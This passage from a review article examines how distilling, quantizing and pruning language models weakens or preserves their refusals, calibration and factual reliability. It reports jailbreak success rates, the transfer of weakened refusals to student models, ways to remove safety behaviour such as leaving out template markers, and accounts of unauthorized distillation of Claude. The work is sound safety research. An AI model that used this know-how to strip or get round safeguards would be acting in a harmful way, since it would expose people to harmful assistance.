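| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, from Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

All three students complied more often after training with the markers. Without them the changes were small, except for Llama's on HarmBench.

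Helpful answers could have this effect because nothing in the data teaches the student when to be unhelpful. Every example makes a helpful opening more likely after the marker that begins the assistant's reply, which is also where refusals begin. Suppose the student opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and with a helpful answer 10% of the time. If training raises the helpful opening's logit by 3 regardless of the prompt, the probability of a refusal falls to 31%. The same change would lower a 99.9% probability of refusal only to 98%. This fits the results on AdvBench, where the requests are blatant and no distilled student complied with more than 6% of them.

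Distillation itself may not be the main cause of the increased compliance. Budathoki and colleagues also trained students on Dolly's written answers alone, without a teacher's probabilities. With the markers, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, about the same as with a teacher. Only the Llama student did much worse with a teacher, complying with 39.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 22.5% without one.

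Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template matters more than the teacher's, but in their results the large losses seem to occur only when both teacher and student see the template markers. When only the student saw them, Gemma complied with 18.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, slightly less than when neither model saw them. A student whose teacher sees a different format may learn less of everything. Some of the differences are probably noise, too. For example, a Llama student trained on an even mixture of the two formats complied with 23.1% of HarmBench requests, fewer than one trained entirely without markers.

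Training with the markers also changed the refusal direction far more than quantization does. The direction's cosine similarity to the original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75, whereas it stayed above 0.97 in all of Kadadekar's quantized builds. It was also at least 0.97 in students trained without markers, including the Llama student that complied with 29.8% of HarmBench requests. A student can therefore refuse less often even when its refusal direction barely changes, as quantized models can.

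Leaving the markers out of training is an easy precaution, but students trained this way gained only between a sixth and a half as much on instruction-following, depending on the model. The protection is also easy to remove, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave the markers out when using it. When Budathoki and colleagues left them out of the test as well, the Gemma student trained without them complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model.

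### Students trained on safe answers

Max Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to teach small models to refuse in many languages. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three students on its answers. They then tested the students on MultiJail, a different set of 3,150 prompts, on which o1-mini gave unsafe replies only 3.1% of the time.

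| Student | Unsafe replies before | After training on all answers | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Learning from a safer teacher made Gemma and Qwen less safe, while Llama's change could have been due to chance. Gemma's large loss persisted in repeated runs, which averaged 19.7%. It also persisted when Max Zhang and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on. Larger students also became less safe, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

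Part of the problem seems to be that o1-mini's answers were too sophisticated. An AI judge classed 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while engaging with a dangerous subject, for example by steering through an unsafe role-play. A small student may copy the engagement without the judgement that kept it safe. After training only on simple refusals, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they began, and Gemma's drop in safety shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0. But the smaller dataset also meant less training, which may explain some of the improvement.

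Max Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student may also amplify the teacher's remaining weaknesses and forget its own earlier safety training. All three students lost 5 to 8 points on school mathematics, which looks like forgetting. But forgetting can't be the whole cause, because the students trained on simple refusals lost about as many points and two of them became safer.

Zhexin Zhang and colleagues gave R1 jailbreak prompts, kept only the answers that a classifier rated safe, and trained four reasoning models on 1,000 of them plus 100 answers to harmless questions. After this training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of unsafe replies to plain harmful questions fell from 60% to 20%. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%, a difference of six questions out of 50.

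They attribute this largely to a pattern they call "weak vacillation", in which R1's reasoning rejects the harmful request but wavers over its harmless packaging, such as whether to stay in the character that the jailbreak prompt assigned. These traces pass the classifier because they contain nothing harmful. The pattern appeared in 33% of R1's answers before filtering and 66% afterwards. Students trained on it learned to comply with part of a harmful prompt. In a smaller experiment with 250 training examples, removing every other risky pattern did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the rate of successful attacks from 45% to 21%.

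Discarding every risky answer would have left only 6.6% of the data. Zhexin Zhang and colleagues instead changed R1's instructions, telling it to refuse harmful requests immediately, in both its reasoning and its answer, without considering other ways to fulfil them. The table shows their results averaged over the four models, which have 7 to 32 billion weights.

| Training data | Success of PAIR attacks | Harmless requests refused | Average score on mathematics and coding |
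|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| R1's ordinary safe answers | 63% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| R1's answers under the new instructions | 13% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| One fixed refusal, without reasoning | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

R1 was the teacher for both the weak result and the strong one, so the choice of answers mattered more than the choice of teacher. A good set of answers made the students much safer, but it also caused some over-refusal and lowered their reasoning ability by about two points.

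Training on plain refusals was less reliable here than in the multilingual study. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was exactly as unsafe on average after this training as before, perhaps because the examples contained no reasoning leading to the refusal. The training also cut the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 92.2% to 52.2%. Advice to train students on simple refusals may therefore suit ordinary chat models better than reasoning models.

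### Distillation after unlearning

A model that refuses dangerous requests still has the knowledge to answer them, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use it. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge, but most methods only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. Distillation can make the removal last longer, as Lee, Foote and colleagues found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025).

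Researchers trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean. After suppressing its Korean, they trained a new network with random starting weights to match the suppressed model's outputs. When they then tried to teach both models Korean, the new network learned it much more slowly than the suppressed model, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. They got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model trained on arithmetic.

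The random starting weights were essential. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never seen Korean. The bilingual model's outputs became nearly identical to its teacher's, but it still relearned Korean quickly because its old weights retained much of what it needed. Many commercial student models start from pretrained weights, as the R1-Distill models did. Such a student could keep dangerous knowledge from its own pretraining even if its teacher had unlearned it.

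Training a network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and then repairing them by distillation. They call this method UNDO:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

The setting α controls how much of the old weights to erase, and β scales the noise. A higher α made the removal more durable but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest, UNDO made relearning as slow as in a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much compute as that retraining.

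The results were less impressive on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Their students were also the same size as their teachers and so no cheaper to run. A developer who already plans to distil a smaller model could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost, though the benefit may not carry over to smaller students.

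### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained only on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B. If weakened refusals can pass to a student in the same way, checking the training text for harmful content won't be enough to prevent it.

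König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's reduced tendency to refuse passes to its student. They steered two teachers' activations away from refusal, at several strengths, and had the teachers answer 1,000 harmless prompts. For each strength, they trained a student on those answers, starting from the same model as the teacher. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded.

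| Push away from refusal | Llama-2-7B teacher | Llama-2-7B student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues summarize this with a transfer ratio, the student's increase in harmful compliance divided by the teacher's:

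τ = (student of weakened teacher − student of normal teacher) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

For Qwen at the strongest push, τ is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, so the student took on 61% of the teacher's loss. Qwen's students got steadily worse as their teachers did. Llama's students hardly changed until the teacher complied with nearly everything, and then took on 25 to 32% of its loss. (At the strongest push, 19% of the Llama teacher's replies were incoherent, so the 25% figure is more reliable.)

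It's less clear that the transfer was subliminal. A teacher that has lost its refusals may also add fewer warnings to ordinary answers, and a student could learn this difference from the visible text. König and colleagues removed only repetitive or failed answers. They also didn't test whether pushing the teacher in a random direction would have had the same effect.

The training method is another possible explanation. All their students were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, a developer who trains all of a student's weights may face little risk. The risk also seems to be largest when the teacher and student come from the same base model, so it matters more for companies that distil their own models than for those that copy a rival's.

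The students of König and colleagues' unweakened teachers barely changed, but harmless training damaged the students of Budathoki and colleagues much more. König and colleagues trained each student on answers from its own original model, which gave the training little to overwrite, while Budathoki and colleagues used Dolly, whose answers were written by people. This suggests that harmless data does more damage the less it resembles what the student would have written anyway, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

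### The dispute over unauthorized distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from Claude without permission. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

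Anthropic argued that models made this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with, for example, biological weapons, but it reported no safety test of any resulting model. It gave fairly detailed grounds for attributing the accounts to the three companies, including IP addresses, shared payment methods and metadata that matched senior staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

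Half of the argument is well founded. The companies mainly wanted coding, tool use and reasoning, and Claude's answers to such prompts would contain few refusals for a student to copy. The experiments on harmless data suggest that such training could even weaken a student's existing refusals.

A model can have safeguards that it didn't get from Claude, because its developer can add safety training afterwards, as DeepSeek did with R1. A developer can also choose which restrictions to copy. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Anthropic also notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, and those students can also lose their teacher's safeguards.

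Wenjing Zhang and colleagues recount a test of R1, a model from DeepSeek, which has been accused of distilling American models. Robust Intelligence, a subsidiary of Cisco, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench on R1, and every attack succeeded. The result shows that R1's safeguards were poor, but weak safety training at DeepSeek would explain it just as well as distillation would.

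The accusations have since grown. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a claim against operators linked to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

American security agencies have backed the general accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much the wider Chinese industry relies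 on it. The agencies' summary presents the harm mainly as a threat to American technological leadership. It lists R1 among the models that DeepSeek trained on answers from American models, but some of the sources it names, such as GPT-5, came out after R1, so it's hard to tell how much R1 itself was trained on such answers.

The number of exchanges doesn't show whether distillation made these models less safe. To test this directly, researchers could take an open model with a known refusal rate, train one copy on a rival's coding answers and another on the same amount of coding text from elsewhere, and compare how often each copy refuses. If the refusal rate fell by about the same amount in both, the cause would be narrow training rather than the source of the answers.

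## Pruned models, and small models trained from scratch

Instead of distilling or quantizing, a developer can prune a large model or train a small one from scratch. Pruning half a model's weights usually reduces its trustworthiness more than quantizing the model to 4 bits, though it doesn't always reduce refusals more. Comparisons with small models trained from scratch are harder to interpret, because some well-known small models were made by shrinking larger ones.

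### Pruning and quantization on the same benchmark

Lin and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-1.1-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using both SparseGPT and Wanda, without retraining. The average score across ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness fell in all 18 pruned versions, by 1.0 to 10.1 points. The average for Qwen2.5-7B, the only model they both pruned and quantized, fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points after pruning but changed by less than half a point when quantized to 4 bits.

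Llama lost the most robustness, which covers how well a model handles noisy wording and unfamiliar kinds of input. Lin and colleagues describe the loss as nearly 10%, but it was larger by their own scores, which fell from 71.6% to 61.0% in the best case and 47.3% in the worst.

The pruning pattern also mattered. The table shows the average scores for SparseGPT.

| Model | Original | No fixed pattern | 4:8 | 2:4 |
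|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 64.0% | 60.5% | 58.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 51.6% |

Both patterns remove half the weights, but 4:8 leaves more choice about which ones. Suppose that in a run of eight weights, the four most important are the first three and the fifth. A 4:8 pattern can keep all four, but a 2:4 pattern has to keep two from each half, so it removes one of the first three and keeps a less important weight instead. The 4:8 pattern allows 70 choices of which four weights to keep, while 2:4 allows only 36. However, 2:4 is the pattern that Nvidia's chips speed up.

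The averages can hide large changes. When Wanda pruned Llama in the 2:4 pattern, its ethics score fell from 81.3% to 59.6%, but its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%, so the average fell by only 4.2 points. The higher fairness score may just mean that the model had become too damaged to show a consistent preference, since removing weights is unlikely to have made it twice as fair.

### Safety scores for seven techniques

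Lin and colleagues didn't test refusal, but von Rad and colleagues did, using seven compression techniques on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreak prompts, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. They set the original model's score at 100.

| Technique | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98.0 | 93.1 |
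| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| Wanda, no fixed pattern | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, no fixed pattern | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 86.4 | not tested |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 84.2 | not tested |
| Low-Rank Clone | not tested | 71.9 |

Low-Rank Clone, like Minitron, combines pruning with distillation. AWQ and SmoothQuant did well on both models, which fits Lin and colleagues' preference for quantization. But they rated GPTQ as more reliable than AWQ, and here GPTQ lost 13 to 16 points. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern also harmed Qwen's safety less than pruning without a pattern, although it harmed trustworthiness more.

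A badly damaged model can still score well on safety. The Llama model that SparseGPT pruned in the 2:4 pattern kept 99% of its safety score but lost most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. A model that damaged may be unable to give useful help with a crime. Across 17 combinations of model and method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation between retained performance and retained safety (−0.04). With so few combinations, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result doesn't support using accuracy as a safety check.

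The two studies' distillation results also differ. When Lin and colleagues distilled Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B, the student improved on all four measures, by 1.6 points on average. Their student started as a complete chat model, whereas Minitron started as half a network. Some of Minitron's loss may also come from missing safety training, since *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) notes that the public version with fewer layers isn't explicitly aligned to follow instructions.

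### Broken text and hidden bias

An earlier study also found that pruning did more damage than quantization. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Zhichao Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compressed the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, a chat version of Llama-2. They pruned individual weights, with and without a fixed pattern, but no whole layers. Quantized models stayed close to the originals on bias and toxicity, while pruned models diverged clearly once they had lost about 40% of their weights.

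Some of the pruned models looked safer than the originals. Under the crudest method, which removes the smallest weights, toxicity fell almost to zero because the models no longer produced real language. Zhichao Xu and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting safety and text quality together.

Pruning can damage a model in ways that perplexity doesn't reveal. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) gave models texts about people and asked questions that the texts didn't contain enough information to answer. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but the share of answers that relied on a stereotype rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no increase in bias at the same pruning level. All three models became more biased after losing 70% of their weights, but their perplexity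 also rose by at least 63%, which a quality check would probably catch.

### Removing whole layers

Structured pruning can sharply reduce refusals. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed two to seven layers from each of four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%. Pruning also removed nearly all of the models' ability to do mathematics or call software tools. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusal phrases and didn't judge whether the other replies were harmful, so some of those replies may have been useless text.

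A short period of retraining restored many abilities, but it restored refusal reliably only when the training data included harmful requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues also calculated a balanced score, the average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless ones answered. This score fell only from 73% to 72%, because the model answered more harmless prompts as well as more unsafe ones. A developer who looked only at this score would have missed the loss of refusals on unsafe prompts.

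Some models reuse one block of layers several times, and running fewer loops reduces computation much as removing layers does. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports that running fewer loops raised the rate of help with harmful requests from 3.8% to 20.5%. After a single loop, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as at full depth. The information needed to refuse was therefore already present, but the computation that turns it into a refusal seems to happen later.

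### Small models trained from scratch

Lin and colleagues advise quantizing a larger model instead of training a small one, based mainly on results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 4 bits, this model averaged 63% to 64% on their benchmark, compared with 45% to 52% for four models with 360 to 500 million weights. This is good evidence for choosing Qwen2.5-1.5B over those four, but it is still a very small model. The full-precision Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 55%, mainly because it scored 28% on fairness, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 72%.

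Without the erratic fairness scores, the quantized 1.5-billion-weight model still scores higher on trustworthiness, averaging 60% to 62%, compared with 45% to 53% for the four smaller models. On privacy, however, SmolLM2-360M scored 48.6%, about 8 points more than the quantized model. Lin and colleagues estimate that the quantized model is also slower, often taking 1.2 to 1.5 times as long per token as a 16-bit model with half a billion weights.

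Zhichao Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage at a larger size. Tülu-2-13B at 8 bits needs about as much memory as Tülu-2-7B at 16 bits. The two scored almost the same on general knowledge, 56.7% and 55.8%, but on a truthfulness test the larger model scored 55.6% and the smaller one 32.3%.

Larger models also tend to resist jailbreak prompts better. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families, but that size does not reliably predict vulnerability across families. A quantized model that still refuses what the original refused may therefore be safer than a smaller model from the same family. A well-trained small model from another company could still be safer than either.

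*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average against 61% of the small models tested. Attacks on the Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 families succeeded 20% to 40% of the time. Lin and colleagues list Llama-3.2 among the pretrained small models, but according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions by pruning Llama-3.1 and then distilling. So one of the safer families of small models came from pruning, and pruning doesn't have to make a model unsafe if enough training follows.

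### Pruning that strengthens refusal

Pruning can also make a model refuse more. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for weights that contribute more to unsafe replies than to safe ones. They collected both kinds of reply from the model itself and used a version of Wanda's score to measure how much each weight mattered to each kind:

importance = score on unsafe replies / score on safe replies

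They found the part of the network where the highest ratios were concentrated, removed 10% of that part's weights, and recalculated the scores. They repeated this until about 3% of the model's weights were gone. The table compares the results for Mistral-7B with those for a version that lost 3% uniformly in a single pass.

| Version | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Quality out of 10 |
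|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Pruned in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruned step by step | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The step-by-step version refused 93.2% of harmful requests, up from 55.7%. The success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 54.0% to 21.8%. But over-refusal doubled, and the model ran no faster than the original.

The contrast with ordinary pruning arises because the two methods keep different weights. Ordinary Wanda removes half the weights and keeps those that matter most on general text. Weights that help the model refuse and weights that help it write malware may both look unimportant on such text, so Wanda can remove either kind. Si and colleagues removed far fewer weights and chose those linked to unsafe replies.

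Those links can be concentrated in very few weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, greatly reduced harmful replies by removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-weight model. The weights they identified using malware requests also affected hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful replies, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge.

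Refusal also seems to be concentrated in certain parts of the model, though less neatly. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. The feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights, which combine information across tokens. In all six searches that added feed-forward layers in groups of four, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful group to add first. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B lost many refusals even though Dhoka and colleagues left those layers in, so other layers must matter too.

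Recognizing harm, refusing, and producing harmful text seem to depend on partly separate sets of weights. This helps explain why the same pruning method can leave one model's safety almost intact and damage another's. It also means developers can deliberately protect refusal. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, at a pruning ratio of 30%, sparing the parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat that matter for alignment reduced missed refusals from 35.3% to 21.6%. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, instead trained models to spread safe behaviour over more of the network, which made that behaviour harder to remove by pruning.

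### How far developers use pruning

Pruning individual weights saves little in practice. Von Rad and colleagues found that removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights without a pattern raised throughput by only 2%. The 2:4 pattern raised it by 72% to 75%, but neither version took up less memory. AWQ, a quantization method, reduced the file from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes. The speed tests used long prompts and replies of only 16 tokens, so they measure how fast the model reads a prompt more than how fast it writes a long answer. On Apple hardware, Rath and Maliakkal found that pruning without a pattern saved neither storage nor time.

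Developers prune models mainly to get a head start on training a smaller one. In *Small LLMs*, Yufeng Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 200 billion tokens, removed half its layers and retrained it on 50 billion more. The pruned model averaged 64.4% on eight capability tests, compared with 60.7% for a model of the same shape trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. A third model, trained from scratch on all 250 billion, reached 66.2%. Pruning therefore helps mainly companies that already have the large model.

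Several companies combine pruning with distillation. Mistral made its Ministral 3 models by repeatedly pruning and distilling Mistral Small 3.1, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). The developers of the Korean model Mi:dm 2.0 Mini also used both methods. In a trial described in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), a pruned and distilled model with 1.8 billion weights beat one trained from scratch on most benchmarks and used about 4.5 times less computation. Models made this way go through so much further training that their refusals probably depend more on what that training contains than on which weights the developer removed.

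## Confidence, factual reliability and bias after compression

A compressed model that still refuses harmful requests may be less reliable on ordinary ones. It can lose facts, give wrong answers with high confidence, or rely on stereotypes. Average scores for these properties often change little in models quantized to 4 bits or more, but many individual answers change.

### Measuring calibration

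A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this ideal. Testers sort the model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, and N is the total. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 20 points. If it gives ten more at 60% confidence and five are right, that group's gap is 10 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 15 points.

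The confidence figure usually comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that a long answer doesn't look uncertain just because it is long. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.71.

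A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is 70% confident in every answer and gets 70% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Researchers therefore also measure how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. This score, AUROC, is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

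### Steady scores and changed answers

Accuracy, like the refusal rate, can stay nearly the same while many answers change. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

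The flips nearly cancel out even though a question with four options has three wrong answers and only one right one. This is because models tend to choose their wrong answers by narrower margins, so compression changes those answers more often. When Llama-2-70B was right, its top answer was on average 76 percentage points more probable than the runner-up, compared with 43 points when it was wrong. One 4-bit format changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

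Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Quantization would make 30 of them wrong and change 53 of the wrong ones. If 18 of those 53, about a third, become right, accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Flips matter to anyone who checked the original model on particular questions and expects the same answers from the compressed copy. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse replies in conversation. Larger models flipped less, but even Llama-2-70B flipped 3% to 8% of its answers when quantized to 4 bits.

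### Confidence after quantization

Quantization can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that prefers one of two answers by 51% to 49% before quantization and by 95% to 5% afterwards. An accuracy test would show no difference, but a service that sends answers below 80% confidence to a human would no longer send this one.

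The tests covered eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on nine benchmarks, giving 72 combinations. At 4 bits, expected calibration error increased in 67% of combinations with the NF4 format and in 58% to 65% with three ordinary GPTQ builds. If quantization shifted calibration in a random direction, the error would increase in about 50%, so chance could easily explain the lowest GPTQ figure but is a less likely explanation for the NF4 figure. Accuracy fell more consistently, in 76% to 85% of combinations.

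The effect was larger when a model had to decide whether a text contained the answer to a question. Models quantized with GPTQ, using encyclopedia articles as calibration text, agreed with their originals on only 74% of these decisions. Agreement rose to 85% when three-quarters of the calibration text was questions that were hard for the original to classify. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, this mixture preserved the original's answers slightly less well than calibration on randomly chosen questions, so no single calibration text was best for every task.

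Confidence may still help to identify wrong answers even if compression has shifted the percentages. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions in four subjects. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 in the 5-bit format Q5_K_M and from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits. The subjects ranked in the same order in both formats, but this would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is only modest evidence.

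Adjusting a model's confidence scores after quantization can't undo every change. Changing the temperature leaves the answer options in the same order, so if quantization changed the model's top answer, the original answer isn't restored.

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantization often improved calibration in vision-language models trained on carefully selected data and worsened it in those trained on noisy web data. However, maintaining or improving calibration generally required further training as part of quantization, which most people who make 4-bit copies don't do.

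ECE also fell in 100 of 105 comparisons that Wu and colleagues made on one set of questions, but this is weak evidence that calibration improved. They had adjusted each build's confidence scores to match its accuracy on a fifth of the questions, so the low ECE on the rest was partly a result of that adjustment. Some of the biggest drops came from models that had stopped working. A 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B got 1% of answers right and assigned almost no confidence to the answers it had lost, which counts as good calibration.

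There is less evidence on distillation. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) cites earlier work in which student models that learned from a teacher's probabilities became less overconfident and made up fewer facts. That benefit may not extend to students trained only on written answers.

### Which facts go missing

Wu and colleagues tested 11 quantization and pruning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 short factual questions, which the models answered from memory. The table shows how many questions Llama got right before compression but wrong afterward.

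| Build of Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.13 | – |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 8.45 | 22.3% |
| AQLM, 4 bits | 8.45 | 56.5% |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 9.29 | 22.6% |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 9.89 | 35.0% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 10.04 | 53.0% |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 1,613 | 97.3% |

The two 4-bit builds had the same perplexity, but AQLM, a method designed for very low bit widths, lost two and a half times as many answers as GPTQ. Comparing their perplexity would not have revealed this difference.

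When a compressed model gets a question wrong that the original got right, compression hasn't necessarily erased the fact, because the original may have given the right answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one. The original Llama answered only 26% of the questions correctly, so GPTQ's 22.3% loss is about six answers per 100 questions, partly offset by newly correct answers.

On PopQA, Wu and colleagues found that compressed models lost a larger share of their right answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones in 93 of 105 comparisons. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. On a second set of questions, this happened in only 48 of 105 comparisons, so it isn't a general rule. Perhaps many of the right answers about obscure people were easy to guess, for example a nationality from a surname, and such guesses would survive compression.

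The models often remained fairly confident in answers that had become wrong after compression. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama's median confidence in these answers was 0.50 for obscure subjects and 0.60 for popular ones. A perfectly calibrated model is also wrong four times in ten at 60% confidence, so this doesn't prove that Llama was overconfident. But a user couldn't rely on low confidence to identify the facts the model no longer got right.

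### Bias when the right answer is "unknown"

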